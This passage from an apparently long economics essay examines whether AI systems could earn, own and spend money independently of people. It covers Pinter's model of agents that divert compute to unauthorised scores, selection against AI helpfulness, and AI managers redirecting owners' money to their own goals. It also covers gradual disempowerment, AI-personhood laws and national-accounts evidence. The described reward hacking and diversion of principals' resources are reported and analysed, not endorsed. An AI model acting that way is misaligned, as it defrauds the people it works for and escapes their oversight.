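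*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), which cites a 2025 version of Ely and Szentes's paper, describes AI agents that prices influence directly. The agents care about their firm's profit but also about a score they can earn through unauthorised work, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When agents divert computing power to the score, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. Because further diversion would now sacrifice more profit, agents divert less than they otherwise would.

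The restraint weakens if diversion also makes a disaster more likely, since a disaster would reduce profits but not scores. The economy can then settle at either low or high diversion. People consume less at high diversion, but they still consume something. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with relatively low diversion. These estimates are the models' guesses, not measurements of AI systems. The agents' goals also stay fixed in Pinter's model, so selection cannot gradually remove their concern for profit, whereas it could in a world like that of Ely and Szentes.

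In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to check their agents. If all firms check more, agents do more useful work at first, but wages then rise, which makes that work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off if firms do it together.

Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour AI systems that sometimes help people, even when people's checks are imperfect. In their model, helping people slows an AI lineage's growth, but people may restore helpful systems after a lineage-wide failure. Suppose such failures happen in 2% of AI generations and helping reduces a system's growth by 10%. If people's checks are perfect and the AI cannot repair itself, selection favours lineages that help people 20% of the time. If people restore helpful systems less than about 86% of the time, and unhelpful ones correspondingly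 more often, selection favours lineages that never help.

The result here is a threshold, rather than all-or-nothing as in Ely and Szentes, because detection works differently. A lineage that helps slightly less often loses a proportionate amount of human support, so small deviations have no special advantage. But in the same example, even with perfect checks, the help disappears once a lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can. Any help that survives may be too little to keep human numbers from falling.

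In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers protection provided by other agents rather than by human buyers. The agents in his model farm and trade, and each divides its output between sending it to people and investing in its own expansion. Agents that send more grow more slowly, so he asks whether built-in rules on sharing and trading could keep them from dying out.

If people have to provide the protection, someone has to bear the burden. Lo and Zhao assume that it falls on the people who check AI systems, while others share the benefit. They find that when everyone benefits equally, the people who check gradually die out. Their model treats checking as an inherited habit. A government could instead pay inspectors out of taxes, and a fixed limit on how many copies a machine may make would give them a clear rule to enforce.

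## Who owns what AI earns, and whether AI can become a buyer

Machines can replace human customers only if somebody lets them decide how to spend money. Ely and Szentes showed that production could shift away from human needs even while people owned every firm, but the machines in their model earned nothing. Whether AI could both earn and spend depends on who owns its earnings and who decides how to use them.

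### How people could lose their place in the economy

Kulveit and colleagues note that labour receives 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. They argue that this is why it serves human wants as well as it does. In their example, customers can pay for coffee mainly because they do useful work themselves, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, whether or not they care about the people who drink it.

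AI could break this arrangement by taking away wages. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sums to do. If AI can do that too, workers can't move into more complex jobs. Labour's share of income then falls, and household spending falls with it unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

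People could also let AI make decisions about money. Firms may let it choose their staff, suppliers and investments, and consumers may let it choose what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to do this, because having managers check every decision slows a company down. Firms can copy AI workers for the cost of computing power, and they pay no payroll tax on them. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they may stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

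Both changes weaken people's influence over what the economy produces. Workers gain little by striking if AI can do their jobs, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters account for few of the sales. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on ordinary shopping, through which people steer production without meaning to. As AI systems control more resources and make more of the choices, firms can earn more by serving AI operations, and the economy can keep growing in ways that are of no use to people.

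This last step needs more support than the others. Wages that workers lose become somebody else's income, and an AI that chooses suppliers for a firm normally acts for the firm's owners. For growth to shift towards AI operations, AI systems must either own the money or spend it in ways the money's owners would not want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, perhaps through shares or a universal basic income, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other business pays better. Entertainment could still be almost free, since AI can produce it cheaply.

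Relative disempowerment would be enough to remove the limit that human demand places on AI income. If AI systems spend a growing share of all income on their own projects, AI income can outgrow human spending even while human spending rises. Absolute disempowerment also requires something scarce that both humans and AI systems need, like the land in Korinek's model.

### The case that people would still own everything

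*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a sympathetic critic, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that if AI systems receive no wages either, all income comes from capital, which people own. People could also use very capable AI to invest that capital. In the delivery example, the computing company's profit of 30 belongs to its shareholders whether a person or an AI runs the servers.

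Competition may force an owner to let AI run a firm without supervision, but the owner can still collect the profit. An AI-owned firm would have no lower costs or better products than one that an AI runs for a human shareholder. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore explain why people would hand over decisions to AI, but not property.

AI systems might nevertheless receive pay of their own. The critic expects them to multiply, as in Hanson's model, until each earns only its upkeep and can save nothing. Their spending on computing power would still be demand, possibly a great deal of it, but it would be derived demand as long as people held all the money that was free to spend. If AI systems did earn more than their upkeep, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

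The critic still expects a bleak result for most people, with wages disappearing and wealth concentrating among the minority who own capital. But this is a transfer from some people to others, so the final buyers would still be human.

The argument about subsistence pay is the weakest part of this case. One reader replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. The critic conceded that AI pay would probably not fall all the way to subsistence, but expected it to come close. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, mentions that sufficiently intelligent machines might also keep their pay higher by collecting "agency rents", the extra money employers give up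 to someone whose work they cannot fully check. Unsupervised AI managers would be well placed to collect these rents.

### Kulveit's replies

Kulveit answered in the comments that the objection amounts to everyone owning index funds and the state taxing AI. He doubted that a fund could track an economy during a radical transformation. Another commenter, replying on his behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A third responded that the same rules would restrict AI systems at least as much. This seems right. Limits on who may invest help explain why some people would fall behind others, but not why people would fall behind AI.

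Kulveit's point about enforcement is stronger. Property is worth something only while a state protects it, and people who live off capital depend on that protection more than workers do. Someone who can still work can earn a living after losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have no way to do so. States might also become less reliable protectors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, has little reason to ensure that they are represented.

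In February 2026 Kulveit took this further in a critique of how economists write about advanced AI. He observed that ownership is often a row in a database maintained by a state or a company. That row has force only as long as the state is able and willing to enforce it, and colonial and communist governments have shown how quickly that can change. An economist who assumes stable property rights is therefore also assuming something about who will hold power.

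This argument also applies to property owned by AI. If property depends on power, a government under human control could seize an AI's savings more easily than its voters' savings. Kulveit's argument implies that people have no guarantee of keeping what they own, but it doesn't show that markets alone would move wealth to AI. Political power would probably have to shift first, or at the same time.

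Kulveit also argued that income can be collected in people's names without their having much say over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and centuries ago the king really could decide what to collect and how to use it, but today he can't. Human shareholders might end up in a similar position. One reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. If so, the history resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual loss of influence. The objection weakens the comparison as a forecast, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's main point that one person can legally own an income while another controls it.

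The critic could accept Kulveit's view that an AI with its own goals and capital is a consumer, because the critic objected that AI would have no capital to spend. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how an AI could get control of money.

### Control with and without ownership

The most direct way for an AI to become a buyer would be for the law to let it own property. It could then keep whatever it earned beyond its running costs, and no shareholder could claim the money. The survey *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that legal personhood might allow AI systems to accumulate resources and concentrate power, although some scholars favour a form similar to that of companies to give AI systems incentives to behave safely.

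An AI could also direct a company's retained earnings without owning anything. A company legally owns its assets, and its shareholders own claims on the company. Managers, supervised by the board, decide how much profit to pay out and how much to keep. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100, and the AI that manages it pays out 10 and spends 90 on servers. A shareholder who wants more cash can sell some shares, but if another person buys them, that person has that much less to spend. Shareholders as a group receive only the 10, unless the company buys back its own shares or a buyer that isn't a person buys them.

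The 90 counts as human saving only if the shareholders could vote for a larger dividend and choose not to. In that case, the servers exist to provide for their later consumption. If the shareholders can no longer change the policy, they own the company in much the same sense as the king owns the customs revenue. The company's accounts would look the same in both cases.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe a case between human and AI ownership. A few people own the AI industry and already consume nearly as much as they want, so the industry reinvests most of its returns, and AI systems increasingly decide how. The owners could withdraw the money but have little reason to. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an AI entity that owns all the capital, because extra consumption by such owners would add almost nothing to human welfare. The economic effect is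 much the same as if ownership had passed to AI, but it is much easier to reverse, because an heir who wanted to consume more could start withdrawing money.

AI agents might also fail to spend people's money as those people want. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software that pursues goals on behalf of human principals, and describes demand for them as derived demand. That description fits only while an agent pursues its principal's goals. "Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment" attempts the best case against its own position by describing a world in which people have to use superintelligent AI to compete, and these systems give their owners a tiny benefit while diverting more than 99% of the value to what the systems themselves want. An owner might accept such terms if doing without the AI would bring in even less.

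The critic found this coherent but unlikely, because AI systems that did not seek power would not stop people from using them to build better ones, and the people in charge would have strong reasons to coordinate once they saw what was happening. But it could be hard to detect, since a purchase that an agent makes for its own purposes with its owner's money looks like any other purchase by that owner. Kulveit adds that AI might change what people want, much as parents shape a five-year-old's tastes. People's money would then be spent as they wished, but their wishes would have come from the AI.

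### What the law allowed in late 2026

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, has considered creating a type of company for AI agents to run. Stan (2026) explains in *Delaware AIC* that an "artificial intelligence company" could hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name, all at the direction of an AI agent. Each company would have a single member, either a person or another company. A member of a US limited liability company is an owner, so under this model the member would own the business while the AI managed its money. The plan would therefore make it easier for AI to direct retained earnings, but it would not let AI own anything.

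*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and had not been introduced in the state's General Assembly. The companies would operate as tests under state supervision. Many of the records they gave to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders might find it hard to learn who was really in control. Delaware's secretary of state presented the plan with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is developing the technology. A 2023 article that Nay co-wrote in *Science* had argued that existing laws in several states do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company.

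Owners can already delegate much of the work of running a shop to AI without a new law. At Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a corporate category for businesses that AI operates, as PYMNTS reported in *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In China, national and local policies encourage one-person companies, in which AI helps a single founder do the work of a larger team. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), the legal scholar Junhai Liu found that officials use the term inconsistently, but some policy documents reserve it for a company whose only shareholder is a human. Under that definition, AI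 can do much of the work while the profit goes to a person.

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction by passing laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). "Can AI be conscious in Ohio" counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that a Kentucky legislator was preparing another.

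Most of these laws deal only with whether an AI can itself own property. According to Fox News, Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, but a company in Utah could still let an AI decide what to do with the company's profits. A Missouri bill would go further and bar AI from holding corporate roles as well as from owning property. None of these measures could ensure that an agent spends its owner's money well.

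In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) believe that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. They warn that it could lead to machine-only corporations, and they recommend that a human should always have control. Even in a state that denied personhood to AI, a company could lack a human owner, because companies can own other companies and two could own each other. A rule requiring human control would cover that case.

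Legal personhood might also do less to create AI buyers than either side expects. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats it as a form of limited liability in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so human owners could split a business into many entities with very little money in each. If one caused harm, the victims could claim only what that entity had. Such an entity would legally own property, but it would be a shell meant to protect the people behind it.

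### How a 1% holding could grow

Like the patient owner in von Neumann's loop, an AI that gained lasting control of some wealth could overtake people simply by consuming less. The figures in this illustration are invented. AI systems hold 1% of all wealth, people hold the other 99%, and both earn the same return. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people consume 4% of their wealth each year. The return raises both holdings at the same rate, so only consumption changes the ratio between them. With continuous compounding, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after *t* years is

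*e*<sup>0.04*t*</sup> / 99

The holdings are equal when this ratio reaches 1, after about 115 years. If AI earns a return two percentage points higher than people do, 0.04 becomes 0.06, and the holdings are equal after about 77 years.

| Years | AI's share of wealth, equal returns | AI's share, two points more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 3% | 4% |
| 50 | 7% | 17% |
| 75 | 17% | 48% |
| 100 | 36% | 80% |
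| 150 | 80% | 99% |

The size of the return determines whether people also become poorer in absolute terms. If people and AI both earn 5%, human wealth grows by 1% a year and has roughly tripled by the time AI catches up and owns half the economy. If both earn 3%, human wealth shrinks by 1% a year and falls to about a third of its original level, although AI's share is the same in both cases.

The example also shows the limits of a safeguard the critic proposed. The state would tax AI, use the money to give everyone capital, and require them to invest it and spend only the return. People's capital would then never shrink, but at a 5% return, an AI that reinvested everything would still catch up after about 92 years. The rule would protect people's living standards while their share of the economy declined.

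The same arithmetic applies to people. A human family that reinvested everything and earned the same return would keep pace with the AI systems, and the critic imagined people doing this to influence the distant future. The example also assumes, as von Neumann did, that natural resources never run short. Most importantly, the AI systems have to get the first 1% and keep it. The human-ownership objection is therefore strongest at the beginning, when taking the money away would be easiest and would seem least urgent.

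A yearly tax of 4% on AI's wealth would hold its share at 1% if people spent the proceeds on consumption, because AI's and people's wealth would grow at the same rate. If AI earned two percentage points more, the tax would have to be 6%.

### Taxing what AI uses

Korinek and Lockwood also arrive at a tax of about 4%, but for a different reason. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of the output on its own goals, and the government can't tax that spending. The government taxes the rest, and the AI reinvests what remains. People live on the tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the tax to harvesting from a growing tree, since a larger harvest now leaves less to grow.

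Let *K* be the capital at the start of a year, *A* the factor by which it multiplies during the year, *d* the AI's own spending per unit of capital, and *τ* the tax rate. Human consumption and next year's capital are then

*C = τ(A − d)K*

*K′ = (1 − τ)(A − d)K*

Suppose capital of 100 becomes 125 by the end of the year. An AI that discounts the future by 4% a year spends 5 on its own goals, which leaves 120. A 4% tax on the remaining capital gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 for the next year. Because the tax applies to the whole stock of capital, it takes about a fifth of the year's gain of 25. Human consumption then grows with the capital, by about 15% a year. A 50% tax would give people 60 in the first year, but it would shrink capital to 60 and raise only 36 in the second year.

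The best tax rate in the simplest version is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4%. It doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or how much it spends on itself. This result depends on people valuing each percentage increase in consumption equally, however rich they are. If they are less willing to postpone consumption for the sake of growth, the best rate in the example rises to about 11%.

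In this model, what AI earns limits what people can spend, which is the reverse of the demand ceiling. Human spending doesn't limit AI's earnings because the AI's own goals supply the demand. This follows from assuming that AI owns the capital and has its own goals, so the model can't show that such an economy will arise. It does show that people could live well in one, provided they still controlled the government.

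Collecting the tax might be difficult. A commenter on "Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment" compared it to taxing corporations, and expected machines to have even more ways to blur the line between consumption, trade, employment and investment. For example, a new data centre might serve the AI's own goals, its future growth or both. Korinek and Lockwood avoid part of this problem by taxing everything the AI doesn't spend on itself, but an AI that wants to pay less would then have a reason to present investment as spending on itself. Kulveit's concern about enforcement also applies, because people in this economy would have no income if the state stopped collecting the tax or passing it on.

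Korinek and Lockwood don't recommend such a tax yet. They prefer to tax what people buy, including AI services, while people are still the main consumers. Taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would fit this approach if they applied only to final customers. A tax on the computing power or robots that firms use in production would discourage investment, and Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep it for a later stage, when AI itself absorbs much of the output. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they say only that taxing AI's accumulation of resources "may become desirable" in the longer term.

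Corporate income tax could be a starting point because it already applies to nonhuman legal entities. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which largely exempts the ordinary return on investment, the very return a harvesting tax would have to reach. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the changes in public finance that advanced AI may require with the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax.

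Korinek and Lockwood also discuss ways to keep AI's earnings in human hands from the start. Governments could hold shares in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds, citizens could receive shares too, and companies could promise in advance to give away part of any exceptional profits. Broad ownership might delay the stage at which AI absorbs most of the output by spreading the returns among people who still wanted to buy things. But the funds would have to pay out. A fund that reinvested everything under AI management would have the same effect on demand as the satiated owners it was meant to replace.

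Money alone may not protect people if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy. Korinek's 2018 slides therefore list a "human reservation" as well as a guaranteed subsistence income. Under the reservation, people would hold restricted property rights that kept some scarce resources for their use.

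## What national accounts show about growth led by investment

An economy that no longer needed human customers could grow while household consumption stood still. In the national accounts, investment would then rise as a share of GDP and consumption would fall. The Soviet Union after 1928 and China after 2000 both moved partly in this direction.

### Consumption, investment and trade between firms

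In 2025 household consumption made up about 68% of US GDP and private investment about 18%. Government purchases added about 17%, and imports exceeded exports by about 3% of GDP. Korinek found the same shares for consumption and investment in the 2018 accounts, so the first years of the AI boom hardly changed the split between the two.

Businesses already trade with each other on a large scale. US gross output is about 1.8 times GDP, so firms spend about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of income the economy creates. This figure leaves out some trade, because statisticians count only a shop's or wholesaler's margin, not the full price of the goods it resells.

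If AI firms sold more and more to one another, the ratio of gross output to GDP should rise. It fell slightly in the third quarter of 2025, when real gross output grew at an annual rate of 3.2% and real GDP at 4.4%, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Firms' purchases of inputs were therefore growing more slowly than GDP.

A rising ratio of gross output to GDP would not prove much either. In China's input-output tables for 2007 and 2012, gross output was about three times GDP, mainly because China had so much manufacturing and a manufactured product passes through many firms. The ratio also changes whenever firms merge or split up, even if they do the same work as before.

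The shares of consumption and investment are more informative. The table gives approximate figures, and the Soviet ones are the economist Abram Bergson's estimates in 1937 prices.

| Economy | Year | Household consumption, % of output | Investment, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928 | 80 | 13 |
| | 1937 | 53 | 26 |
| China | 2000 | 47 | 34 |
| | 2010 | 35 | 47 |
| | 2024 | 40 | 40 |
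| United States | 2025 | 68 | 18 |

### The Soviet Union: a state in place of customers

Soviet planners came close to trying Tugan's scheme deliberately. In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an engineer at the state planning agency, used Marx's two departments to calculate what would happen if the country kept more of its new machines for making more machines. Suppose machine factories produce a fifth of their own value in new machines each year, and nothing wears out. If planners put a quarter of the new machines back into machine factories, that department grows by 5% a year, and if they put back half, it grows by 10%. With the higher share, the makers of consumer goods get fewer machines at first but more later.

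Household consumption fell from about 80% of output to about 53% in nine years. The state forced this shift by taking grain from the countryside to feed the towns and pay for imported machinery, and several million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. In those years consumption fell while industry expanded, as in Tugan's example.

Measured Soviet growth depends on the prices used to add up output. Bergson put growth between 1928 and 1937 at nearly 12% a year in 1928 prices, but at less than half that in 1937 prices. Machines were scarce and expensive in 1928, so 1928 prices give more weight to the goods whose output grew fastest. The same problem affects estimates of AI-led growth, because the price of computing power falls as its supply expands.

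Soviet growth led by investment lasted about four decades, not counting the war years. By Western estimates, the economy grew nearly 6% a year in the 1950s and about 2% a year in the 1980s. By then investment had risen to about a third of output, and the stock of machines and buildings was growing roughly twice as fast as output. Additional machines were therefore adding less and less to output.

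William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), attributed the Soviet slowdown mainly to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily this can be done. If it is 1, doubling the amount of capital per unit of output halves the return on further capital. Easterly and Fischer's explanation requires an elasticity of about 0.4, at which the same doubling cuts the return by more than 80%. Other economists blame weak incentives and slow innovation instead. The two explanations are hard to separate using the statistics because both predict that extra machines will yield little.

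Neither explanation involves a shortage of customers. The state ordered steel and machine tools regardless of what households bought, and people queued because the shops had too little to sell. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a large economy can grow for decades without consumer demand to guide it, if some other buyer has the money and a reason to keep ordering. That buyer was a government run by people, which wanted weapons and promised its citizens abundance later, so the case does not show that growth can happen without human purposes.

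If Soviet returns on investment fell because machines could not replace workers, capable AI and robots would remove the cause, and the fall would be a poor guide to an economy in which machines could also run the machines. This complicates the lesson that "Beyond AI Taking Jobs" draws from the United States, the Soviet Union and China, where it observes that investment-led growth always came to an end.

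### China: investment for foreign shoppers and future tenants

China's household consumption fell from about 47% of GDP in 2000 to about 35% in 2010, but it nearly doubled in absolute terms because GDP grew by about 10% a year and was 2.6 times as large by 2010. Investment grew even faster than consumption.

Returns on investment in China held up well at first. *The Return to Capital in China* (Bai, Hsieh and Qian, 2006) estimated that capital earned about 25% a year from 1978 to 1993 and about 20% after 1998, which was no worse than in many countries that invested much less. Later figures look weaker. In the 2000s China invested about 40% of GDP and grew by about 10% a year, so each extra yuan of annual output took about 4 yuan of investment. In 2024 it invested about 40% but grew by only 5%, so each extra yuan took about 8 yuan of investment.

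Much of this investment served consumers who do not appear in China's consumption figures. Exports exceeded imports by nearly 9% of GDP in 2007, and many of the factories built in those years supplied American and European shops. New flats, built for future occupants, also count as investment. Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang estimated in *Peak China Housing* (2020) that property and related industries accounted for as much as 29% of the economy.

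Several things slowed the boom. Foreign demand collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008, and the government replaced it with construction funded mostly by debt. Total debt outside the financial sector rose from about 140% of GDP in 2008 to more than 280% in 2024. The working-age population began to shrink. When the government restricted lending to property developers in 2020, many could not finish the homes they had already sold, and builders started work on more than 60% less floor space in 2024 than in 2021.

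Weak consumption contributed but was probably not the first cause. Builders ran out of credit and of buyers for more flats, which is close to what Keynes had warned of. Low household spending then made it difficult to replace construction with other domestic demand, and China again relied on foreign buyers, with a trade surplus of more than $1 trillion in 2025. China therefore supports the ceiling argument better than the Soviet Union does, although its investment has exceeded household consumption for more than two decades and is still about 40% of GDP.

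### AI spending and American growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as fast as in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that statisticians had raised their first estimate of 3.4% because of higher consumer spending and stronger business investment, especially in software and the AI build-out. 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, reported that consumption grew by 4.2%, fixed investment by 12% and business spending on equipment by 21.8%.

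Multiplying these growth rates by the shares of GDP given earlier shows roughly where the growth came from.

| Component | Growth at an annual rate | Points of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 4.2% | 2.9 |
| Private fixed investment | 12% | 2.1 |
| Exports minus imports | | −3.2 |
| Changes in stocks, and government | | 2.5 |
| **GDP** | **4.3%** | **4.3** |

Consumption grew almost exactly as fast as GDP, even in a quarter of exceptional business investment. In China during the 2000s, by comparison, GDP grew about three percentage points a year faster than consumption.

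The negative figure for trade makes AI's contribution hard to measure. 牛 connects the large drag from trade with imported chips, memory and servers. If a company installs a $100 server with $80 of parts from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 and imports by $80, so US GDP rises by only $20. An estimate that counts the whole server therefore overstates what AI adds to US income. A ceiling on worldwide AI income should still count the whole $100, because the other $80 is income abroad.

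*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) says only that AI investment accounts for a "substantial share" of economic growth. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, estimated in GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* that about a third of US growth was related to AI capital spending. Under either description, most of the growth came from other sources. AI also supports consumption indirectly, because rising share prices make wealthy households more willing to spend. If AI shares fell, some of the consumption in the table might disappear along with the investment.

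### Suppliers that pay their own customers

AI companies need much more money than they earn. Their investment needs first exceeded their own cash flow in 2025, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). By July 2026, analysts expected the five largest data-centre builders, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), to invest over $1 trillion in 2028, up from a recent forecast of less than $600 billion.

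Lenders and shareholders supply the difference. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. The November report also suggests that AI companies' demand for capital may be raising interest rates around the world, whereas Imas's slump requires savings that nobody wants to borrow.

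"Circular" refers to deals in which a technology company invests in an AI company that then buys the investor's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $30 billion for shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $10 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $30 billion in sales and a $20 billion profit. But the $30 billion it received was its own money, so in effect it has spent $10 billion making chips and swapped them for shares in the lab.

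The deal pays for real chips and the wages of the people who made them. Statisticians leave the share purchase out of GDP because it only changes who owns the lab, but they count the chips as investment. The deal therefore creates measured income in the year it happens, although the shares are worth $30 billion only if the lab later finds customers of its own.

A chipmaker that finances a lab's purchases of its chips resembles a shop that lends its customers the money to buy its goods. The shop can report excellent sales for a while, but it will get its money back only if the customers earn money elsewhere. On a chart of payments, the deal looks like a small closed AI-to-AI market because money passes between the chipmaker and the lab and no consumer appears.

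These arrangements also make many firms depend on hyperscalers' spending decisions. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that if hyperscalers slowed their spending, chipmakers, builders, AI labs and private lenders would all lose revenue at once (Fortune, 2026). Some data centres belong to contractors that lease them back to hyperscalers under long contracts with exit clauses. In a slowdown, these contractors and their lenders could be left with buildings that nobody wants to rent.

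### The later sales that investors expect

AI investment on this scale makes sense only if investors expect more than this year's sales. The Bank of England's July report explains that share prices depend on forecasts of strong long-term earnings, and that those earnings depend on how soon businesses and households adopt AI and whether they find it worth the cost.

A rough calculation shows how large the later sales must be. Suppose hyperscalers invest $1 trillion in a year, the equipment lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10%. The equipment must then bring in about $264 billion a year after running costs. If hyperscalers invest the same amount every year, five generations of equipment will eventually be in use at once and must together bring in about $1.3 trillion a year, which is about 6% of all current US household spending.

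Sales of this size are possible without AI customers. Hyperscalers sell worldwide, some of the equipment serves their existing advertising and cloud businesses, and part of the money could come from wages that employers stop paying. Buildings last longer than five years, which lowers the required income, though the Bank warns that data centres may become outdated if they cannot support new chips. Chips have short and uncertain lives, and the July report cites an estimate that companies may need over $2 trillion to pay for them over the next five years.

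This spending fits the ceiling argument as long as investors expect people to make the final purchases, directly or through the firms that serve them. Income has risen faster than consumption because investors expect consumption to catch up. If it doesn't, they will lose money, and the boom will have been a temporary departure from the ceiling, which Keynes's account allows.

The argument would fail if the later buyers were also AI and never had to find human customers. AI labs already use a great deal of data-centre computing power to build better AI, but for now they pay for it with money from customers, lenders and shareholders. A bondholder who wants to retire on the interest, like the family that reinvests for its great-grandchildren, is investing so that people can spend the money later.

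### What decoupling would look like in the figures

"Beyond AI Taking Jobs" suggests warning signs that an economy is separating from its consumers. Unemployment would be high and inflation low despite strong GDP growth, consumption would shrink as a share of GDP, and profits would rise as companies sold more to each other and spent less on staff.

Most of these signs were missing in late 2026. Brown put US inflation at 3.8% in the year to October, and 牛 reported that layoffs were close to a historic low. Consumption was keeping up with GDP. Profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, but they usually rise in a boom. Household spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October, and the share of income that people saved rose from 3.6% to 4.1%, but one month is far too short to establish a trend.

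Even if these signs appeared, they would not be conclusive. China's consumption fell by 12 percentage points of GDP in ten years for reasons unrelated to AI, while its factories sold to foreign consumers. High unemployment with low inflation could equally be an early stage of the slump that Imas describes, in which AI companies eventually lose their customers. A better test would have to establish whether the sector still needs the customers it is losing.

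One such test looks at the money that crosses the boundary of the AI sector. Treat all AI-run firms as a single group, and suppose the group pays outsiders 100 a year for staff, electricity, land and materials. If its cash is not to run down, the same 100 must come in from outside:

*sales to outsiders + new outside finance = payments to outsiders*

Suppose AI firms as a group pay outsiders 100. If sales to outsiders bring in 60, lenders and shareholders have to provide the other 40. Payments within the group cancel out, whether AI firms sell each other 50 or 5,000. The group could do without human customers only by cutting its payments to outsiders, which would mean generating its own power, making its own chips and mining its own ore. Evidence that AI had decoupled from human demand would therefore be a sector whose physical output kept growing while its outside sales and outside finance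 both shrank. The growth would also have to outlast the sector's existing equipment, which could keep running for several years.

AI companies were moving the other way in 2026. The Bank of England's July report shows that hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after investment, was falling and likely to fall further, and that they were borrowing more as a result. The present boom therefore depends more on outside money each year it grows. A self-sustaining loop could still develop later, since von Neumann's robot makers might also have borrowed to build their first robots.

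### Why statisticians could miss it

Statisticians do not publish a figure for either side of that equation. They classify an AI purchase by who pays and how long the product lasts, and do not record whether a person or a program chose it.

| Purchase | How statisticians record it |
|---|---|
| A household subscribes to an AI assistant | Household consumption |
| A company pays for AI by the month or by the amount it uses | Intermediate input |
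| A company buys servers | Investment |
| A lab develops a model that it will use for more than a year | Investment in software |
| A company's AI agent rents computing power for a goal of its own | Intermediate input of the company |

The last row matters most for a closed market, and it looks the same as the second. If the agent bought servers instead, the purchase would look the same as the third row. Consumption's share of GDP might fall as such purchases spread, but an economist could not tell from the accounts whether firms were preparing to serve people later or had stopped serving them.

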